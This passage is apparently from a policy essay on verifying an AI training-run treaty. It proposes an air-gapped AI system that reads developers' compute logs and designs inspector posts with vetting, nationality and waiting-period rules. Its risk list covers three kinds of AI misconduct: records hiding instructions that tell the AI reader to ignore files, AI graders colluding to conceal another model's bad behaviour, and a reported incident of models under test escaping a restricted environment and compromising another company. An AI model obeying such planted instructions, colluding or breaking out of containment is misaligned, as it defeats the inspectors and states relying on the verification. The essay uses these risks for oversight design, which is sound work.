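Suppose a treaty limited the size of training runs. The developer and the secretariat would agree on a question, such as whether any run in the past six months had exceeded the limit. They would then install an AI system at the developer's site, on a computer with no outside connection. The system would read the computing logs and answer yes, no or uncertain. People from both sides would check that the answer contained nothing else, then erase the computer's memory. If the answer was uncertain, two inspectors could examine the relevant logs.

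The OPCW already does something similar by hand. Its Confidentiality Annex allows the Secretariat to put inspection reports into a less sensitive form, if necessary, before sending them to other states. An AI system could do this earlier, so that inspectors never saw most of the sensitive details. It would be most useful for answering precise questions about large volumes of routine records.

The method would bring several new risks:

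- *Missed violations.* When METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, Charnock and colleagues report. An AI reader could give a confident but wrong answer, and no human would have seen the evidence.
- *Manipulation.* A developer could hide instructions in its records that told the AI reader to ignore certain files. It could also arrange the records so that the agreed question had an innocent answer.
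- *Collusion.* Charnock and colleagues discuss the danger that an AI system used to grade a model in training might help that model conceal bad behaviour. The same could happen if an AI reader judged another AI system, especially one closely related to it.
- *Leaks and escapes.* The incident at OpenAI began when models under test broke out of a restricted environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI reader with a connection to the outside world could be a bigger danger than a dishonest inspector.
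- *Hidden power.* The few people who chose the system, wrote its instructions and installed its updates could influence every finding. They would need stricter checks than the inspectors they replaced.

Short answers limit how much can leak. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), roughly enough to pass on four random letters but not a training method. A free-text report of several pages could hide far more.

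The secretariat could measure how often the AI reader misses violations by putting fake records of violations in test files and counting how many it detects. It could choose a model with downloadable weights, so that the developer, the host state and other members could all examine the same copy. It should also let inspectors read a random sample of the real files. This would require trusting a few people with the secrets, but without the sample nobody could tell whether the system had missed something the agreed questions did not cover.

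### A scheme for three posts

The following scheme is an illustration for a secretariat whose members include the United States, China and many countries without frontier developers.

| | Site inspector | Model evaluator | Records custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Checks chips, power use and computing logs at data centres | Tests models and examines training at developers' offices | Runs the secure archive and carries out access decisions |
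| Checks before hiring | Employment history, references and police certificates | The same, plus a mixed panel's review of finances and personal ties | The same as for evaluators, repeated every three years |
| Nationality | Any member state, but no inspections of companies from home | Works in pairs, with at most one person from a country with a frontier developer | Two custodians of different nationalities must approve any change to access |
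| Shares | Sells direct holdings in frontier developers and major chip suppliers | The same | The same |
| Maximum service | Seven years | Five years | Fifteen years |
| Wait before joining a frontier developer | Six months on full pay | One year on full pay | One year on full pay |
| Secrecy | No end date, with fixed release dates for commercial information | The same | The same |

The proposals for vetting, waiting periods and declarations of interest come from Charnock and colleagues, while Anthropic and *Frontier AI Auditing* support a narrower ban on shares. The nationality rules, lengths of service and differences between posts are inferences, mostly from the experience of the OPCW, the IAEA and the inspectors in Iraq.

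A five-year limit for evaluators is a compromise between keeping skills recent and reducing departures. Suppose the secretariat had 35 site inspectors, 40 evaluators and 30 people in records and technical support on the custodians' terms. About five inspectors, eight evaluators and two support staff would leave each year. That total of 15 is the same as under a seven-year limit for everyone, but the archive would lose experienced people less often. If each person were paid $200,000 a year, the waiting periods would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 12% of the payroll.

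For example, an American engineer who joined from Google as an evaluator in January 2028 would sell any shares in developers and chip suppliers, and do no work on Google for the first two years. During the first year, the engineer would test other companies' models but not read about their training methods. A Kenyan colleague would work on the same assessments and sign the same reports. If the engineer stayed for the full five years, the secretariat would pay them for another year after they left, until January 2034, when they could return to a developer.

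### Objections from a firm, a host state and a state with no frontier firm

A developer would object that eight evaluators a year would leave with knowledge of its own or its competitors' methods, and that a year might not be long enough to make that knowledge harmless. Governments could not dismiss this objection, because companies can help stop an inspection regime before it begins. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the treaty on biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets.

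Charnock and colleagues make a good case that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators may in some respects pose less risk than a developer's own employees, who can often go straight to a competitor. If only 5% of OpenAI's 4,000 employees left in a year, 200 people would leave, many with more detailed knowledge than an evaluator. The developer should be able to give the vetting panel evidence against a particular evaluator, but should not be able to choose its own evaluators.

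A host state would worry more about spies than about competitors. The US government might say that a mixed panel could never detect a well-trained Chinese agent, and that even a single evaluator could learn of a serious weakness in American software. It could refuse individual evaluators, as states can at the OPCW, and keep the most dangerous results at the company. But if it refused everyone with the necessary skills, better staffing rules would not help, and the secretariat's governing body would have to decide whether the inspections it could still carry out were good enough.

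*A state with no frontier developer* might find the scheme unfair for the opposite reason. Its citizens could get many of the site inspection jobs, but Americans and Chinese would probably lead most of the model evaluations at first. The state would also receive few details about dangers that might affect its own hospitals and banks. The secretariat could partly address this complaint by training evaluators from such countries and letting them lead assessments once they had enough experience. It should also promise to warn every member of any danger that required action, without explaining how to exploit it. Until more countries had experienced evaluators, the pairing rule would at least mean that someone with no national developer to protect had seen the evidence behind each evaluation.
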